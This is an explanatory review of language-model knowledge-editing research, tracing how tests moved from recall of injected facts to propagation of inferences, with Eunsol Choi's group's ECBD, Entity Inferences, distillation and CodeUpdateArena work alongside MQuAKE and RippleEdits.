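# Eunsol Choi's influence on how knowledge editing is tested, and her students' later research

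## How were edits to a language model's knowledge tested before 2023?

Knowledge editing means changing a trained language model's parameters to add or correct a fact. The parameters are the numbers that determine which words the model predicts after a given text. Training sets these numbers using a large body of writing, and they store the model's factual knowledge. Eunsol Choi, a researcher in natural language processing, began studying knowledge editing with her students and her colleague Greg Durrett through their work on outdated knowledge in models. They asked whether a model updated with a new fact could also make inferences from it.

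Language models need edits because facts change after their training ends. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gave the example of a model trained in 2019, which might still rate Theresa May as more likely than Boris Johnson to be prime minister of the United Kingdom. Retraining a large model for every change of office would be too expensive. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) therefore defined a narrower task, which was to find new parameters that make the model give a preferred answer to an input and its rewordings without changing its answers to anything else. In one example, a model gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia, and the edit had to change the answer to "Windhoek".

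### Four ways of making an edit

A simple way to edit a model's knowledge is to fine-tune it for a few steps on the new fact alone. The model usually learns the fact, but Mitchell and colleagues warned that a model trained on one example tends to overfit, failing on rewordings of the fact and changing its answers to unrelated questions.

MEND, their alternative, starts from the same gradient, the direction in which fine-tuning would change each parameter. It passes this gradient through a hypernetwork, a second network that has learned from many sample edits to turn raw gradients into less damaging updates. For a single token, the gradient of a d × d weight matrix is the product of two vectors of length d, so the hypernetwork can work with 2d numbers instead of d², which makes the method practical for models with over ten billion parameters. Researchers still use MEND, for example in *Evaluating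 and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026).

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes a fact without using a trained editor. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats a weight matrix W in one middle layer as a store of keys and values. The key k\* represents the subject ("Space Needle"), and the value v\* is a vector, found by optimisation, that makes the model produce the new object ("Paris"). The edit replaces W with W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where C summarises the existing keys and Λ is scaled so that the new matrix maps k\* exactly to v\* while disturbing the other pairs as little as possible.

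MEMIT extends this to many facts at once. It solves for them jointly and spreads the change over several layers, the third to the eighth in the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-J reproduced 96.7% of the new facts after 10,000 edits with MEMIT, compared with 21.0% when ROME was applied one fact after another.

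### The usual test

*Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?* (Onoe, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates knowledge editing with the injected fact "X was born in Z". Suppose the model gave X's birthplace as Y before the edit. The tester checks that it now completes the sentence with Z, then asks again in other words, such as "What is X's birthplace?" Both checks measure recall, which means reproducing an injected fact in the same words or in a paraphrase. Asking about something else, such as which team Messi plays for, measures specificity, the extent to which the edit leaves the model's answers on unrelated matters unchanged.

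Propagation means using an injected fact to draw conclusions that the injected text does not state. For example, a person who learned that X was born in Lyon would also know that X was born in France. The usual test contained no questions that required this kind of inference, so a model could pass on recall and specificity without any propagation.

Much of the test data came from zsRE, a question-answering dataset that Choi helped write in 2017 as a doctoral student. De Cao and colleagues began using it to test edits in 2021. In the version Meng, Bau and colleagues used, each record held one fact, one paraphrase of it and one unrelated fact. The unrelated fact was nearly useless for detecting harm from an edit. An unedited GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) got 24.2% of these facts right, and after edits by seven different methods it got between 23.2% and 24.9% right. Edits mostly harm facts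 about neighbouring subjects, which a random draw from all possible facts seldom includes.

Meng and colleagues therefore built CounterFact, 21,919 records of deliberately false statements, each with questions about similar subjects whose answers should not move. The results on GPT-2 XL separated the methods clearly. The figures are the percentage of cases in which the model gave the appropriate answer the higher probability:

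| Method | Injected fact | Paraphrase | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

After MEND inserted the false claim that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the model said that the physicist Robert Millikan worked in medicine too. CounterFact also tested what the edited model wrote freely about the subject, by comparing its vocabulary with that of texts about other subjects sharing the new property. This measures slightly more than recall, since a text about a physician should mention more than the word "medicine". But word frequencies can hardly show whether the model made an inference or just used a relevant keyword.

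### Had anyone tested for inferences?

In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) added an "update success rate" for entailed data to the existing measures. They edited a model to accept "A viper is a vertebrate" and then checked whether it also accepted "A viper has a brain". They used "belief" in a weak sense, by which the philosopher Daniel Dennett allows that raccoons have beliefs. They tested a small model with about 100 million parameters, which they had fine-tuned to label statements true or false.

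Edits succeeded on the injected statement almost every time. On the entailed statement, the success rate was 72.5% with ordinary gradient descent and 75.5% with the best learned editor, a difference well within the margin of error. The model had given the entailed label in 58.3% of these cases before the edits, so the edits did carry over to some entailed statements. But after ten edits in a row, the rate fell to 61.3% with gradient descent and to about 50%, the same as chance, with the learned editor.

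In June 2022, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues published another such test in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*. They injected "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson" and asked "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?", which has a different answer from the injected one. They reported that existing editors failed to distinguish facts that follow from an edit from those that do not. Their own method, SERAC, leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It stores the edits in a separate memory and uses a second model whenever a question seems to concern one of them.

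So others had the idea of testing propagation before Choi's group did, but their tests were narrow. They used true-or-false statements or questions produced by automatic rewriting, and the conclusion usually followed from the injected fact in one short step.

### Choi's group and SituatedQA

Choi joined the University of Texas at Austin as an assistant professor in August 2020, after a doctorate at the University of Washington on how machines understand entities in text. At Texas, she and Durrett supervised Yasumasa Onoe, who finished his doctorate in 2023. Michael J.Q. Zhang began his doctorate under Choi in 2020 and transferred in 2024 to New York University, where Choi now teaches. She is still his advisor.

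The group began its work on outdated knowledge by studying questions rather than edits. *SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021), which won an outstanding paper award at the EMNLP conference, collected questions whose answers depend on when or where someone asks them. The answer to "Who made the most three point shots in the NBA?" was Reggie Miller in 2005 and Ray Allen in 2014. The first COVID-19 vaccine "authorized by our government" was Pfizer's for an American and AstraZeneca's for a South Korean. Zhang and Choi estimated that about 16.5% of the questions in NQ-Open, a widely used set of real search queries, depend on context in this way.

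Then they divided questions by whether the answer had changed since 2018, roughly when the training data for the systems of the day ended. A model answering from its parameters alone was right on 28.8% of the questions with stable answers and 5.3% of those with new ones. They also tested a system that looks up passages in Wikipedia before answering. Replacing its December 2018 edition of Wikipedia with one from February 2021 raised its accuracy on changed answers only from 7.2% to 11.5%, still about 15 points below its accuracy on stable ones. Further training on newer questions raised accuracy on changed answers to 17.2%. A newer Wikipedia was evidently not enough to keep such a system current, though many researchers had assumed it would be, because the parameters that select and read the passages also needed updating.

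### Entity Cloze by Date

Changing an answer a model has already learned is an awkward way to study how it learns, because the old answer is still in the parameters and competes with the new one. Entities that did not exist at training time avoid this problem. In *Entity Cloze By Date* (2022), Onoe, Zhang, Choi and Durrett built a dataset of such entities, called ECBD. A "cloze" is a sentence with a gap to fill.

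They first used Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, to date entities. An entity qualified if Wikidata gave a date for its start, announcement, discovery, inception or introduction, and they assigned it to the year of the earliest such date. The resulting set includes storms, films, companies, sports events and products, such as Hurricane Ida and the Apple Card. It excludes people, because a person's birth date is little guide to when others began to write about them.

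Onoe and colleagues then dropped any entity whose English Wikipedia article had fewer than 500 words. They used the first sentence of each remaining article as the definition sentence, which briefly describes what the entity is. From the rest of the article, excluding the opening paragraph, they sampled sentences that mention the entity by name or by a known alias. They removed part of each sampled sentence to make a probe sentence, which tests what a model knows about the entity.

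The gap had to come after the entity's name, because models such as GPT read from left to right and can use the name only if it precedes the gap. It also had to begin within ten words of the name. Half the gaps are noun phrases and half are random runs of one to five words, which cover knowledge that a database of facts would miss, such as how people use a product. For example, the answer to "mRNA vaccines do not affect or reprogram ___" is "DNA inside the cell", and the answer to "AirTags can be ___ the Find My app" is "interacted with using".

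Few models would hit on exactly those words, so a count of right answers would be a blunt instrument. Onoe and colleagues scored by perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. If the missing span has n tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model gives the i-th of them probability pᵢ in its context, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ).

A perplexity of 13 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity is better.

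The dataset has about 35,000 masked sentences on 2,106 entities from 2017 to 2021, plus 8,000 on popular entities of any date for comparison. To test whether the masked words were related to the entities, Onoe and colleagues replaced each name in the popular set with "the entity". The median perplexity of T5, a Google model with 770 million parameters, rose by 32.2%; without the ten-word limit, it would have risen by 25.9%. They acknowledged that the substitution also changes a sentence's style, so some of the rise may be unrelated to knowledge.

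The main experiment used prepending, which puts the new information in the model's input and leaves its parameters unchanged. Each model filled the gaps first without the definition sentence and then with it at the start of the input.

| Model | Popular entities | With definition | Entities of 2020–2021 | With definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 13.02 | 11.04 | 19.43 | 13.60 |
| BART | 22.70 | 21.10 | 28.79 | 22.00 |
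| GPT-Neo | 28.61 | 23.19 | 33.36 | 22.33 |

The figures are comparable only within rows, because the models split text differently and GPT-Neo doesn't use the text to the right of the gap. The definition cut T5's perplexity by 30% on the new entities and by 15% on the popular ones, and the other two models showed the same pattern. This would be expected if the models already had some information about the popular entities and had to get the rest from the definition.

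Over a third of T5's gain may not have come from the information in the right definition, because its score on new entities also improved, from 19.43 to 17.34, when it was given the definition of a random other entity. The random definition made BART and GPT-Neo worse, which supports the main finding. Even the right definition is rarely enough to determine the missing words. For entities from 2020, those words were among T5's ten best guesses 20.8% of the time without the definition and 24.8% with it. Much of what a Wikipedia article says about a hurricane can't be inferred from its first sentence, whatever editing method is used.

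Onoe and colleagues did not edit any models in this study, but they proposed the dataset, ECBD, as a test for knowledge editing and named fine-tuning approaches, MEND and ROME among the methods to try on it. They wrote that existing work had tested whether such methods can inject single facts, but not whether the edited model can "robustly support a broad range of new inferences". They did not cite Hase and colleagues, whose viper example partly contradicts this claim. ECBD made the testing broader by using sentences that people had written for their own purposes about things new to the model, with no fixed list of relations. The group ran the editing methods on ECBD the following year.

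## Can an edited model reason from what it has been taught?

In 2023, Onoe and colleagues ran fine-tuning, MEND and ROME on ECBD and on an easier test that they wrote for comparison. They named the task entity knowledge propagation. Each example has four parts: an entity e, its definition sentence d, a probe sentence x with a gap, and the words y that correctly fill the gap, which they call the gold answer. The tester updates the model's parameters θ on the definition sentence alone,

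θ′ = update(θ, e, d),

and then measures the probability that the updated model gives to y when its input is x, without the definition. Unlike in a test of recall, the injected text may share no words with the answer.

In one example, the definition sentence begins "Dracula is a drama horror television serial developed by Mark Gatiss", and the probe sentence is "Dracula makes me feel ___". The tester fine-tunes the model on the definition, then compares the probabilities it gives to options such as "scared", "athletic", "brave" and "emotional". The edit succeeds if "scared" is the most probable. Since the definition doesn't mention fear, the model has to combine the new fact that *Dracula* is a horror series with something it learned in training, that horror frightens people. But the model might rank "scared" highest even without the edit, because its training data included text about the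 vampire, so the score before the edit matters as much as the score after it. The tester restores the original parameters before each new example.

### Three test sets

The easier test, Entity Inferences, has 170 probe sentences about 85 entities. Some entities are real television shows and natural disasters, and others are people whom Onoe and colleagues invented, such as a film director called Leighanna Smith. Some sentences test a detail stated in the definition, such as a show's genre. Others test common sense, such as knowing that people watch a show and don't eat it. Each sentence has ten options on average, so random guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

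The ECBD set has 1,000 probe sentences about 208 entities dated from January 2020 to September 2021. Only 29 of the answers appear in the definition, compared with 92 of the 170 in Entity Inferences. A third set, ECBD-Easy, contains 152 ECBD sentences whose answers appear word for word in the definition. For instance, the definition of the Mangum Fire places it in Arizona, and "Arizona" is the missing word. ECBD-Easy is close to the older tests of recall, except that its probe sentences do not reword the injected text.

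Onoe and colleagues scored Entity Inferences by accuracy and the two ECBD sets by perplexity. These are the results for GPT-Neo, which has 1.3 billion parameters:

| | Entity Inferences (accuracy, %) | ECBD (perplexity) | ECBD-Easy (perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 34.1 | 38.8 | 21.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 57.7 | 36.8 | 12.1 |
| MEND | 41.8 | 48.6 | 12.6 |
| Definition prepended | 60.0 | 22.5 | 3.2 |
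| Random definition prepended | 27.7 | 55.1 | 35.7 |

On Entity Inferences, fine-tuning did almost as well as prepending, but it damaged specificity. Accuracy on similar questions about other entities fell from 34.1% to 18.3%, a drop about two-thirds as large as the gain on questions about the new entity. MEND avoided this damage, but it raised accuracy on questions about the new entity by only 7.7 points.

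The unedited model's 34.1% is well above chance, probably because some names hint at the answer. In an example on the poster by Onoe and colleagues, the model must choose what "Hurricane Nana (2020)" did to a house from options that include "brewed", "built" and "destroyed", and the word "hurricane" is enough to identify the answer.

On ECBD, fine-tuning lowered perplexity by 2.0, about an eighth of the 16.3 reduction from prepending the definition, while MEND raised perplexity. On ECBD-Easy, both methods achieved about half of prepending's improvement. They were therefore fairly good at making a model reproduce words from the definition but poor at helping it with the rest of the article. MEND was also being used outside its intended purpose, because its hypernetwork had learned to inject single facts and a definition can contain several. *PropMEND* (2025) later trained a hypernetwork for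 propagation.

T5 showed the same contrast on ECBD, where fine-tuning left its perplexity at 17.0 and prepending the definition cut it to 12.4. On ECBD-Easy, the right definition and a random one both gave a perplexity of 13.6, which is puzzling because only the right one contained the answer.

### ROME's results

Onoe and colleagues tested ROME only on GPT-2 XL, the model ROME's inventors had used. Accuracy on Entity Inferences rose from 32.9% to 54.3%, a gain of 21.4 points, though their table prints it as 23.5. Fine-tuning did better by either figure, reaching 64.7% in the paper's conference version. ROME did less damage to specificity, lowering accuracy on other entities by 3.0 points, compared with 7.7 for fine-tuning.

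On ECBD, ROME's perplexity was over 100, and the researchers left it out of the results because its format doesn't suit definitions. ROME requires a subject, a relation and an object. To fit the definition of the 2020 UEFA Super Cup into this format, they had to use "UEFA" as the subject and "was the" as the object, which gives no information about the football match.

A small demonstration suggests that a ROME edit also needs at least one familiar name to have a useful effect. After GPT-2 XL was edited so that Steve Jobs runs an invented company called State Powers, the model wrote that he was known for the electric car and his ideas about energy. When the edit put an invented man, Lawrence Palmer, in charge of Apple, the model wrote that he designed the Macintosh. But when the edit put Palmer in charge of State Powers, so that both names were unfamiliar, the model gave him a role in a television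 series.

### Why did the edits fail on ECBD?

The fine-tuning updates might have been too small. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, was over 150 times lower on ECBD than on Entity Inferences. This may also be why fine-tuning harmed specificity on only one of the two tests.

To estimate the best score fine-tuning could reach, Onoe and colleagues trained GPT-Neo on the probe sentences themselves, answers included. This "train-on-test" score is an informal upper bound, because no method should do better than one that has seen the answers. Ordinary fine-tuning and MEND came fairly close to the bound on ECBD-Easy but fell far short of it on ECBD. Onoe and colleagues also fine-tuned on the ECBD definitions for up to eight passes, at ten times the learning rate of the main experiment, and perplexity rose the longer they trained. So the parameters could change enough to predict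 the missing words, but training on the definitions did not change them in the right way.

They then checked whether the answer appeared in the definition. Fine-tuning improved predictions on average when it did, but few of the other ECBD sentences improved much. They also measured the share of words that each probe sentence had in common with its definition. In Entity Inferences, fine-tuning helped more when the two shared more words. ECBD showed almost no such relation, but about nine-tenths of its sentences had a similarity below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a relation would have been hard to detect. This evidence doesn't fully support their abstract's claim that editing helps "only when there is lexical overlap". Entity Inferences showed some improvement even where the definition lacked the answer.

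### Could anyone have deduced the answers?

Many of the missing words in ECBD do not follow from the definition. For example, one definition says that the 2020 Vuelta a España was the 75th edition of a major cycling race, and the probe sentence leaves out the date when the organisers announced the route, "Tuesday 17 December 2019". An edited model that misses this date has not failed to reason. Onoe and colleagues acknowledged that ECBD is very hard even for people.

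They have a good reply to the charge that the test was impossible, which is that prepending a definition shows how much it can contribute. Prepending the right definition lowered GPT-Neo's perplexity on ECBD by 16.3, while prepending a random one raised it by the same amount, so the benefit came from the content of the right definition. Fine-tuning on the same definition captured little of that benefit.

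ECBD shows that edits give a model much less of a definition's benefit than prepending the definition does, but not how much of the difference is due to missing inferences. A definition in the input also lets a model copy words and recognise the topic, and prepending helped most where the definition contained the answer. Entity Inferences is better evidence about inference, because its answers are easy for anyone who has read the definition. There, fine-tuning nearly matched prepending, but with a large loss of specificity. The abstract's verdict of "little propagation" fits ECBD much better than it fits Entity Inferences.

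The experiments were also limited in scope. Onoe and colleagues left out changes to existing entities because the consequences are hard to trace. When an organisation changes its name, for example, facts about everything connected with it may change too. Their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, all the text was in English, and every result came from a single run, so a difference as small as 2.0 in perplexity is weak evidence. Some of the entities were not really new. One ECBD example is Brexit, which the dataset dates to the United Kingdom's departure from the European Union in 2020, although it had been in the news for years by then.

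### Context distillation

Prepending the definition worked well, but it makes every query longer. Later in 2023, in *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation*, Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues tried to build its effect into the model's parameters. They trained the model to make the same predictions without the definition as it would with it. Askell and colleagues had used this technique, called context distillation, in 2021 in work on aligning a language assistant. Padmanabhan and colleagues knew of no earlier use of distillation for knowledge editing.

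The method has four steps:

1. A generator model reads the definition sentence and writes five continuations of up to 40 tokens each. If a continuation lacks the entity's name, the researchers add it at the start.
2. They make two copies of the model they want to edit. The "teacher" stays fixed, and the "student" becomes the edited model.
3. The teacher reads the definition followed by a continuation, and the student reads the continuation alone. At each position, both give a probability to every possible next token.
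4. Training adjusts the student's parameters to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's at every position after the entity's name. For GPT-Neo, they went over each continuation five times.

The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each possible token, it takes the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's, and it averages these values using the teacher's probabilities as weights. The result is zero when the two agree exactly, and large when the student gives little probability to tokens that the teacher expects. If the continuation c has n tokens and the entity's name ends at token ℓ, the student minimises

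L = (1/(n − ℓ)) Σ KL(teacher's prediction of token j given d and c ‖ student's prediction of token j given c),

where the sum runs over j from ℓ + 1 to n. It leaves out the earlier tokens because the student has not yet read which entity the sentence is about. Training it on them could change its predictions in all sorts of unrelated sentences.

For example, one definition describes the Padma Bridge as a road and rail bridge in Bangladesh, and a continuation calls it "a critical asset for connecting Dhaka" with the western region. Putting the definition before the continuation raised GPT-Neo's probability for the first part of "Dhaka" from about 0.1% to 1.5%, but hardly changed the probability of "asset". The student model therefore learns to associate the bridge with Dhaka and learns little from "asset", whereas fine-tuning on the same sentence would train it on both words.

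Distillation also gives some protection against false continuations. Given a definition of NewJeans, a South Korean girl group formed in 2022, GPT-Neo wrote that the group debuted in November 2007. Fine-tuning on that text would teach the date directly, whereas a distilled student learns to match the teacher's whole range of predictions, and 2007 is only one of them.

### How much did distillation recover?

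Padmanabhan and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 new ECBD sentences about entities from 2022. They used continuations from GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in June 2021, and in a separate test from the model they were editing. The Padmanabhan and colleagues conference version gives these perplexities:

| | GPT-Neo (1.3B) | GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | LLaMA-2 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 31.0 | 32.9 | 8.6 |
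| Fine-tuning on the definition | 28.5 | 30.0 | 9.0 |
| Fine-tuning on definition and continuations | 28.9 | 30.6 | 8.9 |
| Distillation, model's own continuations | 26.0 | 27.6 | 8.0 |
| Distillation, GPT-3.5 continuations | 25.3 | 26.8 | 7.8 |
| Definition prepended | 21.9 | 24.0 | 7.2 |

With GPT-3.5's continuations, distillation recovered 63% of the improvement from prepending the definition on GPT-Neo (5.7 out of 9.1), 69% on GPT-2 XL and 57% on LLaMA-2. Fine-tuning on the definition recovered 27% and 33% on the two smaller models and made LLaMA-2 worse. A statistical test on resampled data confirmed that distillation with GPT-3.5's continuations beat fine-tuning. When GPT-Neo wrote its own continuations, distillation still recovered 55%, so most of the benefit did not depend on a stronger model.

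The model may have become slightly better at predicting Wikipedia's style, since GPT-Neo's perplexity on sentences about unrelated entities fell from 26.1 to 25.6. But this probably doesn't explain most of the improvement, because fine-tuning on the same continuations should also teach style, and it did no better than fine-tuning on the definition alone.

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which Padmanabhan and colleagues swapped the definition or the continuations for those of other entities:

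| Definition | Continuations | GPT-Neo's perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | No edit | 31.0 |
| Another entity's | Right | 33.6 |
| Right | Other entities' | 28.9 |
| Right | Other entities', with the right name added | 26.7 |
| Right | Right | 25.3 |

The wrong definition made the model worse than no edit, even with the right continuations. With the right definition, sentences about other things still gave three-quarters of the full improvement, as long as the right name preceded them. The information came from the definition, and the continuations mostly provided text on which the teacher's and student's predictions could differ. Varying the continuations also helped. In a separate comparison with ten updates, perplexity was 23.5 with ten different continuations and 25.3 with one continuation repeated ten times.

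On Entity Inferences, GPT-Neo reached 65.9% accuracy after distillation with continuations written by GPT-3.5, compared with 60.0% when the definition was prepended. Padmanabhan and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 had added information that the definition did not contain. Distillation lowered accuracy on other entities by 1.6 points, while fine-tuning on the definition lowered it by nearly 16. But when GPT-2 XL learned from continuations it had written itself, it reached 58.2%, less than it had after fine-tuning on the definition.

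### Many entities at once, and false facts

To inject many entities at once, they pooled and shuffled the continuations and trained one model on them. They tried between 10 and 150 entities and averaged three runs. Distillation did better than MEMIT, whose perplexity rose once there were more than 25 entities. MEMIT's inventors had run much larger tests, but those used simple statements linking a subject to an object.

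The abstract says that injecting up to 150 definitions does not harm performance elsewhere. This held for GPT-2 XL, but GPT-Neo's specificity got worse. The dataset had too few entities for a larger test, and the experiments did not include models above seven billion parameters or models trained to follow instructions.

Distillation was weaker at injecting false statements. On 150 records from CounterFact, it made GPT-2 XL prefer the false answer 79.3% of the time, and 68.0% when the question was reworded. ROME scored 100% and 95.3%. The test for neighbouring subjects was stricter than the original, with the false statement placed directly before the question, as in "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Louvre is in". The unedited model preferred the true answer in 53.7% of these cases, the distilled one in 22.8% and the one edited with ROME in 13.8%. Of the edited models, the one fine-tuned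 with a limit on how far each parameter could move did best, at 40.9%, but it preferred the false answer on only 42.7% of reworded questions.

Padmanabhan and colleagues suggested that blatantly false statements may harm specificity more than true statements about new things do. Recall may be lower simply because the student model is trained to match a teacher that has the false statement in its context. Even with "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" in its context, the teacher may still give Paris a good deal of probability.

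## How did other researchers, and the group itself, take the question further?

ECBD tests things that are new to a model, but many practical edits change a fact about something the model already knows, a case that Onoe and colleagues had left out. In 2023, two other groups built tests for this case from databases of facts, in which a program can follow the links from one fact to the next.

### MQuAKE

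*MQuAKE*, which Zexuan Zhong and four colleagues posted on 24 May 2023, tests edits with multi-hop questions, which require a model to combine two or more facts. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the model should also change its answer when asked who is married to the British prime minister. To do so, it has to combine the new fact with one it learned in training, the name of Sunak's wife.

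*Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) describes two commonly used parts of the dataset. One has 3,000 cases, split equally between questions of two, three and four hops. The other has 1,868 cases about changes over time, each with a single edit. About three-quarters of them need two hops. Every case in both parts includes three wordings of its question.

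MQuAKE's format is easier to work with than ECBD's. The answer follows from known facts, so a tester can mark it right or wrong instead of measuring perplexity on words that nobody could have deduced. Unlike definition sentences, the edits also fit the subject, relation and object format that ROME requires. However, MQuAKE covers only consequences that a chain of database facts can express, so it excludes common-sense questions like the *Dracula* one in Entity Inferences.

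MQuAKE also includes the separate steps of each question, which helps to locate a failure. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) uses them to test an edited GPT-J on a rewording of the injected fact, then on the step the edit should not have changed, and then on the full two-hop question. If the model gets both steps right but the full question wrong, it has failed to combine them.

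The dataset has had its own problems. Zhong, Lu and colleagues, a different group, reworked it in *MQuAKE-Remastered*, arguing in the subtitle that multi-hop editing "can only be advanced with reliable evaluations".

### RippleEdits

In July 2023, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, published a broader test called RippleEdits. By an edit's ripple effect they mean all the other facts that a model must add, change or drop to stay consistent with it. They check six things, all within two steps of the injected fact. One of their examples is a false edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the member of Parliament Nicholas Carminowe:

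| Criterion | Question | Answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who are Carminowe's siblings? | Prince, as well as those he had before |
| Compositionality I | What do Prince's siblings do? | Member of Parliament, singer |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe, Tyka Nelson |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince, under his full name? | Carminowe, Tyka Nelson |
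| Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have besides Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | Mattie Shaw, as before |

Logical generalisation and the two kinds of compositionality measure propagation. Subject aliasing is closer to recall. Preservation and relation specificity measure specificity using other facts about the same subject, whereas the older tests used facts about different subjects.

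Cohen and colleagues wrote templates and logical rules for 54 relations and used them to generate questions from Wikidata. Their breakdown lists 2,000 recent facts and 2,000 false ones, although their abstract gives a total of 5,000 edits. They counted only edits that had worked, and only questions for which the model already had the necessary background. Before asking about a person's new siblings, for example, they checked that the model could name the new mother's children. A model therefore couldn't fail for lack of background, as it could on ECBD. But the filter left only 29% of GPT-2 XL's questions about recent facts, and each model was tested on a different set.

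These are the average accuracies (%) for GPT-2 XL on four of the criteria:

| | Logical generalisation | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 39.1 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 34.4 |
| ROME | 26.5 | 37.9 | 37.7 | 37.6 |
| MEMIT | 29.0 | 35.3 | 39.1 | 39.1 |

The relation specificity figures are the most worrying, because the model had answered all of those questions correctly before the edit and none of the answers should have changed. ROME had looked fairly safe on CounterFact because the questions there were about neighbouring subjects and didn't reveal the damage to the edited subject itself.

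Cohen and colleagues sorted samples of wrong answers and found that the edits had usually changed the model's answer without making it correct. After ROME edits to LLaMA, the model kept its old answer in 20.5% of the failures. In 45% it gave a non-answer such as "unknown", and in the rest it gave a wrong answer or irrelevant text. Popular subjects were especially hard. ROME's accuracy on logical generalisation with GPT-J was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because an edit to a popular subject affects more facts.

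Prepending the new fact to the model's input did best here too. Cohen and colleagues put the fact after the words "Imagine that", which beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 on LLaMA.

### Influence or parallel work?

Cohen and colleagues credited Onoe and colleagues with introducing "the task of entity knowledge propagation", described MQuAKE as concurrent work, and noted that Hase and colleagues had tested entailed facts earlier. *MQuAKE* also cites the May 2023 paper among related work. Since all three tests came out within three months, MQuAKE and RippleEdits probably developed alongside the group's work rather than from it. ECBD had been public since 2022, but its definitions and gapped sentences have little in common with chains of database facts. Cohen and colleagues cited *MQuAKE* and another 2023 paper for the idea of editing through the input, although Choi's group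 had prepended definitions the year before.

They also wrote that each earlier benchmark covers "a single consequence of editing". This is a fair description of MQuAKE but less so of ECBD, whose sentences range much more widely.

Later researchers have often given RippleEdits the credit. *ChainEdit* (2025), which works on logical generalisation, states that Cohen and colleagues "pioneered the formal characterization of ripple effects". Both 2025–2026 papers on multi-hop editing described above use MQuAKE. Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) also use it in *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates*, along with CounterFact and zsRE, older tests of recall that are still in use.

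Recent papers cite Onoe and colleagues' work to help justify building something new. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, list its 1,000 ECBD sentences in a table of earlier benchmarks, and they use "knowledge propagation" to mean reasoning from a new fact, much as the group had. They also cite the work as a test of multi-hop reasoning, which is a loose description of filling gaps in Wikipedia sentences. Such citations show that people in the field know the work, but they are weaker evidence of influence than running its tests would be.

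The group itself reused both ECBD and Entity Inferences in 2023, in Padmanabhan and colleagues' work on distillation. When Zeyu Leo Liu, Durrett and Choi built a new editing method in 2025, they tested it on RippleEdits instead.

### When a programming library changes

Before that, the group had studied the question in programming, where a model's knowledge goes out of date whenever a library changes. *CodeUpdateArena* (Liu, Pandit and colleagues, 2024) tests models on tasks that require invented changes to real Python functions. In one example, `numpy.argsort`, which returns the order that would sort a list of numbers, gains a `reverse` option for descending order. The tester updates the model, then asks it to write a program without showing it the description of the change. The changes are invented because real ones soon enter the training data of newer models.

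GPT-4 wrote the changes, the tasks and the tests that check the solutions. At one stage of checking, Liu and colleagues removed about half of the proposed changes as duplicates or too trivial. The final benchmark has 670 tasks, based on 161 changes to 54 functions in seven packages.

The scoring deals neatly with a difficulty that had troubled the entity tests, where a model could sometimes guess the answer without the new information. A solution counts only if it passes every test with the new version of the function and fails at least one with the old version. These are the estimated chances (%) that at least one of five attempts succeeds:

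| | No edit | Description prepended | Trained on description | Trained on worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.7 | 57.0 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 | 71.9 | – | – |
| CodeLlama (7B) | 7.6 | 10.6 | 7.3 | 37.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder v1 (6.7B) | 5.2 | 19.6 | 6.1 | 44.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 (7B) | 6.4 | 22.1 | 7.0 | 47.2 |

Training on the description did almost nothing, much as with entities. Training on worked examples did beat prepending the description. These examples were two solved tasks that used the changed function, mixed with two that used some other changed function. Liu and colleagues contrasted this with the results on entities, but the comparison is uneven because the prepended text only described the change, while the training examples showed how to use it in tasks much like those in the test. The small models were also bad at using a description in their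 input, which made prepending easier to beat. GPT-4 and Claude did far better with the same kind of text.

Some of the gain did not come from learning the particular change. In a smaller experiment with one task per change, Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 only on examples of *other* changes. Its score rose from 4.3% to 21.1%, about the same as with the right description prepended (21.7%). The model had presumably learned what GPT-4's invented options tend to look like and could sometimes guess one it had never seen. When the training included examples of the right change, the score reached 50.3%. The additional 29 points are better evidence that the model had learned the change itself.

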